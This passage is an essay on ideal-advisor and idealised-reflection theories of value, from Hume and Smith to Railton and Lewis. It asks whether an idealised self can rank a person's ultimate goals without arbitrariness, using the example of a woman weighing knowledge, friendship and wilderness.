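# Ideal-advisor and idealised-reflection accounts of value, and whether they can rank ultimate goals without arbitrariness

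## What these accounts claim, and what a non-arbitrary ranking would require

Ideal-advisor and idealised-reflection accounts are theories in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what makes claims about value true. On these theories, what is valuable for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would want or endorse. Philosophers call this improvement idealisation, and it usually consists of more information, a better imagination, more consistent attitudes or more time to think. The idea has roots in the eighteenth century, and many philosophers still find it the most promising way to explain value without supposing that values exist independently of anyone who cares about them.

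These accounts appeal to an improved self because people want things that do them no good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible, and a person who would love pineapple but does not want any because they have never tasted it. A few facts would correct both people's desires. It is harder to see what would help someone who wants several things at once and already knows roughly what she is choosing between.

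Suppose Ingrid values knowledge, friendship and wilderness, each for its own sake. She has to choose between a research post in a distant city, staying in the town where her friends live, and a job as warden of a remote nature reserve. No option fully serves all three values, so she asks which value matters most. On an ideal-advisor account, the answer is whatever a better-placed Ingrid would say. That answer is only as good as the description of the better-placed Ingrid, and the worry is that nobody can describe her without making an arbitrary choice.

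### Why facts about means do not rank ends

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something she wants because it leads to something else. Hume illustrated the difference in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume argued that this chain of reasons must end, since one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, and that reasoning has nothing more to contribute once it does.

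Hume argued in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it can lead a person to choose means that will not achieve her end. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he believes it is not. But if a person makes neither mistake, his preference is not contrary to reason on Hume's view, even if he prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. The same is true if he prefers what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. This last example bears most directly on ranking, because the man orders his ends badly by his own judgment.

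Ingrid's case shows how much this leaves open. Say she has found out everything about her three options and can score, from 0 to 10, how well each one serves each goal. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| Option | Knowledge | Friendship | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research post | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Staying near friends | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Warden's job | 2 | 2 | 9 |

If the three goals count equally, staying near her friends wins with 16 points, against 13 for each of the others. If knowledge counts double, the research post wins with 22. If wilderness counts triple, the warden's job wins with 31. Further inquiry could correct the entries in the table, but the table doesn't include the weights. Counting the goals equally is as much a choice of weights as any other.

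Defenders of idealisation can accept all of this. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) lists a Humean view of means and ends among the attractions of idealising accounts. On these accounts, the weights come from how Ingrid herself would feel or judge once she had taken in the facts. Hume described moral approval similarly. He thought that once a person knows every circumstance, the understanding has no further role, and the verdict is the work "of the heart".

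Idealisation partly consists of correcting mistakes about means. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. He also imagines Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If Denny pictured those lives more vividly, he would donate the money. He has no false beliefs and has not misjudged the means to his ends. The vivid picture changes how much weight he gives one of those ends, and an argument is needed to show that this is an improvement and not just a change. Carlsmith thinks Alfred's case is more or less the only one of the eight examples in his essay that fits the simple pattern of a mistake about means.

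### The schema, and the word "because"

These accounts hold that X is valuable for a person A if and only if, and because, A would hold a certain attitude to X after a certain idealisation. Carlsmith calls a view of this form idealising subjectivism. A ranking requires a comparative version, on which X matters more than Y for A if and only if, and because, A would favour X over Y after the idealisation. Some philosophers include degrees in the initial definition. Kelley, in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, adopts a formula from Dale Dorsey on which a thing is good for someone "if and only if, because, and to the extent that" she values it under the proper conditions.

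Without the word "because", even someone who rejects idealising subjectivism outright could accept the formula. Suppose that values exist independently of anybody's attitudes, and that a fully informed person would always notice them. Then a thing would be valuable if and only if a fully informed person would value it, but her valuing it would contribute nothing to its value.

Plato raised the question of which way the explanation runs in his dialogue *Euthyphro* (available in English in the Perseus online library). Euthyphro suggests that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be dear to some and hateful to others. Euthyphro removes this inconsistency by falling back on what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. He compares being loved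 with simpler cases such as being carried. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, and nobody carries it because it is a carried thing. In the same way, a thing is beloved because someone loves it. But Euthyphro has agreed that the gods love holy things because they are holy. Since holiness explains the gods' love, and that love explains why a thing counts as beloved, he can no longer maintain that being holy and being loved by the gods are identical.

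In modern terms, Euthyphro ends up treating the gods' love as tracking holiness, or detecting something already there. An idealising subjectivist takes the option Euthyphro gives up and treats the idealised response as grounding value, or making the thing valuable. Sobel defines subjective theories of well-being by this feature. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) defend a "Revised Euthyphronic View", on which a theory is subjective if it gives attitudes without warrant a grounding role in well-being.

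If Ingrid's idealised preferences only tracked the importance of her goals, a correct ranking would already exist, and she could judge any procedure by how reliably it found that ranking. If her preferences ground the ranking, she has no such check and the procedure needs some other defence. The idealised Ingrid also cannot put friendship first on the ground that it is more valuable for her, since her putting it first is what would make it so, though she can still be moved by what friendship is like.

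### Three blanks to fill in

Anyone who wants to apply the schema has to specify the attitude, the idealisation and the person whose attitude counts.

The candidates for the attitude include desires, judgements, endorsements, commitments, intentions and plans, and these can favour different goals. Even with all the facts, Ingrid might long for the mountains more than for her friends and still judge friendship more important. Wilderness then ranks first on a theory based on desire, but friendship ranks first on one based on judgement, such as Dorsey's.

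The candidates for the idealisation are even more varied. Carlsmith mentions full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, consistency, intelligence, willpower, dispassion, empathy, and the end point of a long process of argument. Different items could well favour different goals; more empathy, for instance, seems likely to favour friendship. One recurring candidate is reflective equilibrium, a method named by the American philosopher John Rawls. A person begins with her judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that would systematise them. Where the two clash, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they fit together (Brun and Betz 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*).

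The accounts differ over whose attitude counts. Some use the attitude Ingrid herself would have after the improvement. In others, including Peter Railton's, an improved Ingrid forms wishes on behalf of the unimproved one. Still others use the attitude of an impartial observer or of a group of idealised people.

### Complete and partial rankings

A ranking orders terminal goals by importance. It has to be transitive, so if friendship matters more than knowledge, and knowledge more than wilderness, then friendship matters more than wilderness. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, has compared every pair of three holiday destinations but has no ranking of them, because she prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York.

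A ranking is complete if, for every pair of goals, it places one above the other or treats the two as equal. It is partial if it leaves some pair open. Suppose the idealised Ingrid puts friendship above wilderness but has no view about where knowledge belongs. Her ranking is partial. Leaving ties aside, there are six complete rankings of the three goals, and three of them are compatible with hers, with knowledge at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

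An open pair differs from a tie. If a gain in knowledge and a gain in friendship were exactly equal in importance, making either slightly larger would make it the more important one. Where the comparison is open, a slight increase may leave Ingrid just as undecided as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008, revised 2025) describes such cases as incomparability, and reports Ruth Chang's argument that some of them involve a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. The entry also gives a reason not to expect gaps everywhere just because a person has several basic values. Rodin may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Mozart as an artist, yet he is plainly a better artist than Salieri, even though Salieri was a better composer than Rodin.

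Ingrid's question about which goal matters most is somewhat imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes little sense to ask whether pleasure or knowledge is better without fixing an amount of each. More plausibly, Ingrid wants weights that let her compare gains and losses of roughly similar size, and the goal that matters most is the one with the largest weight. She could instead be asking for a lexical ordering, on which any gain in the top goal, however small, outweighs any loss in the others, but it is hard to believe that one more evening with friends outweighs the loss of every forest.

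### Four complaints under one word

Critics mean different things when they call these accounts arbitrary. One complaint is that a philosopher picked the procedure without a reason. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, observes that those who explain value by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. If Ingrid's advisor must be fully informed but need not be perfectly calm, the procedure is unmotivated unless there is a reason for the difference. Answering the complaint requires a reason to give authority to attitudes formed in this way, and that reason must not presuppose the correct ranking that the procedure is meant to find. Sobel believes he has such a reason, which is that only a desire formed with an accurate picture of an option is fully a desire for that option.

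A procedure can also be chosen for the wrong reason. Sobel reports that several critics suspect idealisers of choosing their conditions so that the results will match what they already took to be good. Someone who was always going to put friendship first might specify that the ideal Ingrid is very empathetic, and her choice of friendship would then give no support to that ranking. To answer this charge, a defender has to choose the conditions on grounds that a person with no stake in the result could accept, and has to keep them when the result is unwelcome.

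Indeterminacy is a fault in an account's output. Ingrid might rank knowledge first if she immerses herself in the history of science before spending a winter in the mountains, but wilderness first if she does these things in the opposite order. Philosophers call this path dependence, and if no order is the right one, the account yields several incompatible rankings. A proof that every admissible route leads to the same ranking would answer the objection. A more modest response is to keep only the comparisons on which all the routes agree. The resulting partial ranking may not tell Ingrid which job to take, but it involves no arbitrary choice unless someone fills the gaps by decree.

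The last complaint is that Ingrid's starting point was accidental. She grew up near mountains, and might have cared for the sea if she had grown up in a port. Carlsmith notes that attachments to a home town or a family are generally like this, since a different upbringing would have produced different ones. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes Catherine Elgin's worry that what people accept is "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality", and presents Rawls's method as a response to such worries. The contingency would disappear if reflection led to the same values from every starting point. The other possible answer is that contingency does no harm, because a theory of what is good for Ingrid ought to depend on Ingrid. Subjectivists tend to say this, and it seems to me a fair reply about a person's own good, but it doesn't provide a ranking that binds other people too.

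Answering one of these complaints can leave the others unanswered. Suppose a rule ranks Ingrid's goals in whatever order she preferred at noon on her twenty-first birthday. If she had an order then, the rule yields exactly one ranking, and nobody need have rigged it, but it has no rationale and depends entirely on her history. A drug that left everyone who took it devoted to friendship above all else would avoid indeterminacy and contingency, since people would converge from every starting point, but whoever designed the drug would have chosen the answer. Full information has a respectable rationale and would be difficult to rig, since it is so hard to predict what a fully informed person would want. But it may still give Ingrid different rankings depending on how she becomes fully informed, and even if it gave her only one, a cousin who grew up by the sea might get another.

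## From impartial spectators to fully informed desire, 1757 to 1982

David Hume and Adam Smith gave early accounts of an improved judge. Hume wanted to know why some critics of poetry deserve more attention than others, and Smith wanted to explain how people judge their own conduct. Both listed the conditions a good judge must meet. Neither was trying to help someone like Ingrid choose between her goals, but later philosophers adapted their lists to the question of what is good for a person.

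Some of these conditions are factual. Checking whether Ingrid knows what the research post pays requires no view about how she should live. Others, such as good sense, are hard to apply without some idea of which judgements are good. Still others are factual in content but can be justified only by a value judgement. Conditions of the last two kinds build part of the ranking into the account before the judge has considered anything.

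### The verdict of qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume grants that beauty exists only in the mind of the perceiver, but he thinks that calling the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton is as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, a delicate imagination, practice, wide experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

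Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain delicacy of taste. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key proves that the kinsmen could taste what was there, but not that the wine was good.

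Hume says that whether a particular critic has the five traits is a question of fact. That is easy to believe of practice and comparison, but less so of good sense. He also needs a reason for the traits to carry authority, and the one he gives, that all mankind will agree in valuing such a character, is a value judgement, though a very widely shared one.

The resulting ranking is partial. Hume expects a reader to prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. He thinks no standard can settle such differences when they are "entirely blameless on both sides". He is less tolerant about morals, and refuses to make the same allowance for poets who lack humanity. If Ingrid's choice between friendship and wilderness is like the choice between Horace and Tacitus, Hume's judges would leave it open.

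In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith writes that when he examines his own conduct, he divides himself into two people, one who judges and one who is judged. The judge is an "impartial and well-informed spectator". Smith compares the way this spectator corrects his judgement to the way people correct for distance. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains seems no bigger than the window he sees it through, and he judges its real size by imagining himself somewhere else. Similarly, a man would lie awake if he were about to lose his little finger, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. To compare his interests with other people's, he has to look at both as a third person with no particular connection to either would.

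This procedure could help Ingrid weigh what her friends would lose if she left against what she would gain. It is little help in deciding whether knowledge matters more than wilderness within her own life. Being well informed and having no connection with the parties are both factual conditions, but the reason for letting an unconnected person decide is presumably the moral view that one person's loss matters as much as another's. Campbell (2018), who traces the idea back to Smith's tutor Francis Hutcheson, makes the moral content explicit by requiring the spectator to be benevolent.

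### An observer without attachments

The American philosopher Roderick Firth used the idea of an impartial spectator to define rightness in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. A summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL lists six traits that the observer must have.

| Trait | What it requires | Factual or evaluative? |
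|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing every nonmoral fact | Factual |
| Omnipercipience | Picturing all the facts, and the results of every possible act, as vividly as if they were present | Factual |
| Disinterestedness | Having no special interest in any particular person or thing | Factual in content, but the reason for it looks moral |
| Dispassionateness | Having no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred | Factual in content, but the reason for it looks moral |
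| Consistency | Reacting in the same way to the same act every time | Factual |
| Normality | Being an ordinary human being in all other respects | Factual if "normal" means common, evaluative if it means healthy or sound |

The observer can't be defined as knowing moral facts, or the definition would be circular, since nobody could tell whether an observer qualified without already knowing what was right. The observer also has to know every other fact, because limiting this knowledge to the relevant facts would require someone to decide first which facts were morally relevant.

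Firth took his list of conditions from ordinary practice. People discount a verdict when the judge is angry or stands to gain, and they trust themselves less in the same circumstances. But not everyone has to accept these conditions. A person who thinks anger can reveal an injustice that a calm observer would miss has a reason to reject dispassionateness, and more nonmoral facts may not settle the dispute. Disinterestedness is also a problem for Ingrid, because she cares about these particular friends and mountains. The observer cannot share either attachment, though he might approve of people who have such attachments.

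In 1955 Richard Brandt, who Kawall says embraced the ideal observer approach in his early work, raised a difficulty for Firth's version. Two observers might have all six traits and still react differently to the same act, because the traits leave room for differences in upbringing and culture. Brandt had done fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and reported that Hopi children played so roughly with captured birds that the birds often died. The adults were much less troubled by this than he was. He looked for a difference in factual belief that would explain their reaction, such as a belief that birds feel little pain, but found none.

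The Hopi case gives Brandt's point some support but doesn't prove it. Neither Brandt nor the Hopi adults were omnipercipient, and a perfectly vivid picture of a bird's pain might have led them to agree. Firth could therefore reply that ideal observers would agree, but he would be predicting the psychology of beings nobody has observed.

Firth could also add traits to the ideal observers until they agreed. The word "normal" could already ensure agreement if it excluded observers who reacted strangely, but then the definition would contain the verdict. A reply with fewer drawbacks is to read "any" in Firth's formula as "every", so that an act does not satisfy the formula if only some ideal observers would approve of it. The theory then gives a partial ranking that contains only the comparisons on which all the observers agree. Firth's last option was to relativise the theory, so that an act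 could be right relative to one kind of observer but not another.

Firth wanted people who argue about an act to contradict each other, and they wouldn't if each were describing the reactions of their own idealised self. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends his theory on the ground that it is both absolute and dispositional. The theory refers to how an observer would react, but the standard is the same for every speaker. This defence is most useful where the observers react alike. Where they don't, people who disagree may have a common subject, but neither side has the support of all the observers.

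### What a person would want for herself

Ingrid could consult Firth's observer and still not know which job to take, because the observer might approve equally of all three. She wants to know which life would be best for her. Her own attachments are part of that question, so she doesn't need an impartial judge in Smith's sense. Her advisor doesn't have to agree with her cousin's either. An account of a person's good can therefore drop the requirements of impartiality and agreement, which caused Firth the most trouble.

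John Stuart Mill had already partly addressed this question in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, and he wanted to explain how one pleasure could be better than another without being greater in amount. His test relies on the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one pleasure, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality, and quantity hardly matters. When they disagree, the majority decides.

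At its strongest, this test gives something close to a lexical ordering. Mill believed that people who know both kinds of pleasure rank those of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination above those of bodily sensation, and that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in exchange for all of an animal's pleasures. But Ingrid's three goals all use the higher faculties. She would need a panel of people who know research, close friendship and life in the wild, and Mill gives no reason to expect an overwhelming majority of them to prefer the same goal.

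Most of Mill's conditions for a competent judge look factual, since the judge must have experienced both pleasures and be equally capable of enjoying both. The problem is how Mill applies the second condition. He admits that many people start out loving noble things and later sink into indolence and selfishness, but he answers that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they gave themselves over to the lower ones, so they are no longer competent judges. That may well be true of some of them. But if settling for the lower pleasure is the evidence that a judge has lost the capacity, competent judges can never favour the lower pleasure. Mill would need a test of capacity that doesn't depend on which pleasure the judge chooses.

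It is also unclear whether Mill's judges make a pleasure better or only discover that it is better. Mill says there is no appeal from their verdict, but he compares consulting them to asking experienced people which of two pains is more acute. Most people would assume that judges of pain report a difference that already existed. Sobel reads Mill as helping to inspire later accounts on which informed preference determines a person's good. In Sobel's statement of the root idea, a person's own preference settles what is better for that person, without a panel of judges.

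In *The Methods of Ethics* (seven editions, 1874 to 1907), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick came closer to supplying the weights missing from Ingrid's table. He starts from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and objects that people often desire what they know is bad for them. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because the bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt". People also sometimes get what they wanted and find it disappointing.

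Sidgwick therefore defines the desirable as what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and could perfectly forecast, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like. He includes the first condition because sensible people suppress desires for things beyond their control, such as fine weather or perfect health, without thinking those things any less good. The strength of the desire would match the thing's desirability, so if a perfect forecast left Ingrid wanting wilderness twice as strongly as knowledge, wilderness would be twice as desirable for her.

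A thing can live up to expectations and still be a bad choice because of its consequences, so Sidgwick also needs a definition of a person's good on the whole. He rejects the absence of later regret as a sufficient test because some choices change what people want, and a man may live until death as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. He instead defines a person's future good on the whole as what the person would *now* desire and seek, at the time of choosing, if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. If ten years as a warden would extinguish Ingrid's interest in books but leave her content, the choice should be judged by how strongly she would want that life today if she could see all of it, rather than by her later contentment.

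Sidgwick claims that this definition can be stated entirely in terms of actual or hypothetical fact and contains no dictate of reason. He is nearly right about the wording, although "adequately" leaves open how vivid the imagining has to be. His argument for the wording is less neutral, because his complaint that some conduct makes men desire "their lesser good more than their greater" assumes a way of telling the lesser good from the greater. If he answered that the lesser good is the one the man would have wanted less before he changed, he would need a reason for siding with the earlier desires against the later ones.

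In the end Sidgwick preferred a different account, which he thought closer to common sense. A person's ultimate good, on this account, is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only his own existence to consider. Ultimate good without qualification is what he would desire as a rational being with an equal concern for all existence. Both definitions rely openly on what reason requires. The philosophers who revived his work in the twentieth century mostly adopted the factual definition he had passed over.

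### Informed desire in the 1970s

Sobel counts Rawls, Brandt and the economist John Harsanyi among those who developed or endorsed the full information account. On this view, a person's good is what she would want if she vividly knew all the relevant facts. All three wanted to explain a person's good without starting from a list of good things.

Rawls adapted Sidgwick's definition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he describes a person's good in terms of a rational plan of life. He uses principles of rational choice to rule out some plans. A person should take effective means to her ends, prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and prefer a plan that is more likely to succeed. These principles don't rule out any of Ingrid's options, because each serves one of her goals better than the other two do. To choose among the remaining plans, Rawls uses what he calls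 deliberative rationality. The best plan for Ingrid is the one she would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts, making no errors of reasoning, and having considered what carrying out each plan would be like.

Rawls did not think deliberation would always produce one answer. A person has many aims and no ready standard for comparing them, so she can reach a point where she simply has to decide which plan she prefers. He suspected that hedonism appealed to people partly because it seemed to supply the missing standard. He also considered avoiding the problem by subordinating every aim to a single dominant end. He wrote that this breaks no principle of rational choice but strikes us as irrational or even mad.

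Rawls applied his definition to an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls expected readers to look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid company. But if it really is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass, and counting grass is good for him. Rawls thought such people would be rare, because human beings generally enjoy using their more complex abilities, but he offered this as a psychological generalisation and not as a condition on rational plans.

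The example counts against the suspicion that idealisers always choose their conditions to get the answers they want, since Rawls kept his definition when it gave a result few readers would welcome. Most of his conditions are also factual. The clearest exception is his requirement, shared with Sidgwick, that a rational person care equally about all parts of her life, because someone who cares less about her old age than about next year need not be ignorant of any fact.

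Brandt had by then moved on from ideal observers. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing a person's desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when it could affect the desire. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or the process would produce it.

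The proposal depends on a theory of how people acquire desires. Brandt thought they often do so by association, and that a mistaken association should weaken when the person repeatedly confronts it with the truth. He looked for several kinds of mistake. A desire may depend on a false belief, or parents and peers may have instilled it artificially. It may generalise from an untypical case, as when one bad dog makes a child averse to all dogs. Early deprivation may have made it excessive, so that someone who grew up poor can never feel she has enough money. If Ingrid wants the research post mainly because her parents admired professors, repeated reflection on what professors actually do might weaken the desire.

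Brandt tried to keep values out of the process. The information must come from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and nobody may influence the person with praise, evaluative language, rewards or the prestige of a therapist. The test is causal, so a desire passes if the information fails to remove it, whatever the reason. A desire instilled deeply enough in childhood would therefore count as rational because information could not remove it. David Velleman and Allan Gibbard later questioned whether surviving vivid exposure to the facts gives a desire any authority. The procedure ranks the surviving desires by their strength at the end, which might have been different if the person had considered the facts in another order.

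Harsanyi came to the subject from economics, where preferences usually have to satisfy formal axioms. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", published in 1977 and reprinted in 1982, he held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for a person is that person's own preferences. He meant her true preferences, which may differ from those she shows in her behaviour and are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The first condition is factual, but the third is harder to classify. Psychologists could find out which states of mind promote rational choice if that means only consistent choice, but if it means sensible choice, the condition needs a prior view of which choices are sensible.

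Harsanyi's axioms require a rational person to have a complete ordering of her options, and together they allow an economist to represent her preferences with numbers. Those numbers would give Ingrid her weights, but only if her ordering has no gaps. If full information left her with no view about where knowledge belongs in the ranking, she would fall short of rationality on Harsanyi's theory, while Rawls would say that she had reached the point where she just has to choose.

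Harsanyi kept the impartial spectator, but only in his theory of morality, where a person judges a society by asking how she would rank it if she had an equal chance of occupying anyone's position in it. He also left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social total. His reason was that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else. He did not claim that better information would rid people of these attitudes.

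## The ideal advisor in Railton, Lewis and Smith, 1981 to 1994

Brandt and Harsanyi asked what a person would want if she were better informed. The answer may be of little use to her, because someone who knows everything has different needs from someone who doesn't. During the 1980s several philosophers therefore began to ask what her better-informed self would want for her actual self. This made the better-informed self an advisor, and it was no longer obvious what the advice should be based on.

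### Reasons that start from existing motives

The English philosopher Bernard Williams anticipated ideal-advisor accounts in "Internal and External Reasons", reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981). He was writing about reasons for action rather than a person's good, but both debates use the same kind of idealisation. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why. But Williams thinks it would be odd to say that the man had a reason to drink it, though he thought he had one.

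On Williams's view, a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. He calls such reasons internal. The deliberation can't rely on false beliefs, but it can involve much more than finding means to ends. She might realise that she can combine two goals by pursuing one before the other. She might work out what a vague goal amounts to in practice, such as what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagining an outcome more fully might destroy her desire for it or give her a new one. If two goals conflict irreconcilably, she can consider which one she gives more weight, even if there is no single commodity that both supply in different amounts.

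Ingrid could make considerable progress with these methods. She might discover that the hills an hour from her friends' town offer most of what she wanted from wilderness, or that she could take the research post for ten years and become a warden afterwards. If the conflict remained, she would have to weigh her goals, and Williams gives no rule for doing that.

He also accepts that the deliberative route has vague limits. Practical reasoning uses imagination, and he sees no sharp boundary between thinking something through, inspiration and conversion. If a month in the mountains left Ingrid indifferent to books, it might be impossible to say whether she had discovered a reason or become a different person. Williams does not see this as a defect, because he thinks claims about what people have reason to do are vague in the same way.

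Williams also accepts that a person's reasons depend on the motives they happen to have. He discusses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army, though he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if no deliberative route leads from Owen's motives to joining, the family is wrong to say that he has a reason to join, however badly they think of him.

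Owen's family might ask why deliberation should correct his factual errors but not his lack of family pride. In a later paper Williams answered that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts right and reasoning correctly, while not everyone has moral or prudential concerns. This seems to me a good answer to the charge that the procedure is unmotivated, because it doesn't assume any ranking of goals. But it supports only a modest idealisation, because Ingrid can want the facts about three jobs without wanting every fact about every possible life vividly before her mind.

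### Why an ideal self is a poor model to imitate

The simplest way to use an idealised self is to imitate it, so that what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself in the improved state. In an article for the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the screening times would be useful to this person, but the fully informed version already knows them and so has no desire to look them up.

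Giving the idealised self greater abilities can cause problems, as giving it greater knowledge does. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose idealised self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little bearing on what life would be good for the labourer. Greater self-control can cause a similar problem, as in a case from Gary Watson that the Australian philosopher Michael Smith later used. A squash player, humiliated by a defeat, feels like smashing his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were perfectly rational, he would walk over and shake hands. The actual player should stay away, because he might lose control when he got close.

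Imitation would also distort Ingrid's ranking. One of her three terminal goals is knowledge, but a fully informed Ingrid would have nothing left to learn. She might still treasure what she knows, but she would rank the pursuit of knowledge last because she already had all of it, regardless of how much knowledge matters to the actual Ingrid.

The account gives better results in all of these cases if the ideal self advises the actual self instead of serving as an example to copy. The informed film-goer would want the actual one to check the times, and the calm squash player would want the angry one to go straight to the changing room. Smith called the two approaches the advice model and the example model.

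### Railton and Lonnie

The American philosopher Peter Railton proposed an advice model in two 1986 papers, "Moral Realism" and "Facts and Values". According to his formula, which Shemmer quotes, a person's good consists in what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and with no cognitive errors or lapses of instrumental rationality.

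Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Railton introduces Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink plenty of clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he has no desire for them.

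Railton stresses that this verdict rests on ordinary facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances. Those facts can also explain how people learn what is good for them. If Lonnie happened to drink some clear fluids and felt better, he might start to want them without finding out why they helped.

The example makes the theory look easier to apply than it is. Lonnie already wants to feel better, and Lonnie-Plus only knows a more effective way to achieve that. Lonnie-Plus doesn't have to decide whether comfort matters more than, say, adventure. Railton extends the account to terminal goals by asking what the advisor would want the actual person to want for its own sake. But there may be no fact that settles Ingrid's choice between friendship and wilderness in the way that Lonnie's dehydration settles what he should drink.

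Her advisor would then need some other basis for advising her, and Shemmer points out that the formula doesn't provide one. One person can want things for another without caring about that person's good. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often simply because he wants a cleaner path. Shemmer says that if a fully informed man wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we should conclude that he perversely wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for his actual self.

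A defender could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for a person. Alternatively, the advisor could start from what he wants for himself and leave out whatever the actual person wouldn't enjoy. A man who has trained his palate might want fine wine for himself, but know that his untrained self would get too little pleasure from it to justify the price. Shemmer objects that this standard also relies on pleasure and well-being, the notions the theory is meant to analyse.

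Shemmer instead requires that the advisor's wishes be reasonable, and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could in principle see why they are justified. He also wants the theory to give a determinate answer. He considers four readings of Railton's account and argues that three fail because they make the advisor's wishes differ from the actual person's only in rare cases, give the advisor unreasonable wishes, or leave the person's good indeterminate. The fourth does better on all of these points, but its results conflict with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

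The fourth reading comes from the example of an advisor who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer thinks he could not justifiably want this if conversion would be unreasonable for his actual self. The same limit would protect Ingrid from an advisor who had fallen in love with solitude for no particular reason. It would presumably also leave her with less advice, since full information may permit several answers about which goal matters most and require none of them.

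Railton mainly wanted to remove errors of fact and reasoning, and his conditions for doing so are nearly all factual. He readily accepted contingency. In "Facts and Values" he compares goodness with nutrition, since a food can nourish one kind of creature and not another without this being subjective. He also thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good could fail to engage her even when she was rational and aware. Indeterminacy would be harder for him to accept, because his formula refers to what a person would want, as if there were only one such thing.

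### Lewis and the desire to desire

Railton's advisor has wishes about what the actual person should want. David Lewis also made such wishes central to his theory, but in his account they belong to the person doing the valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis first states the theory roughly, as the claim that values are what we are disposed to value. He then says more precisely that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He has to explain what valuing is, what kind of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

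Lewis argues that valuing cannot simply be desiring. A thoughtful drug addict may desire his next high without valuing it, and may hate himself for desiring it. The addict has no desire to have that desire. Lewis concludes that to value something is to desire to desire it. If Ingrid longs for the mountains but wishes she longed for her friends instead, then on this account she values friendship.

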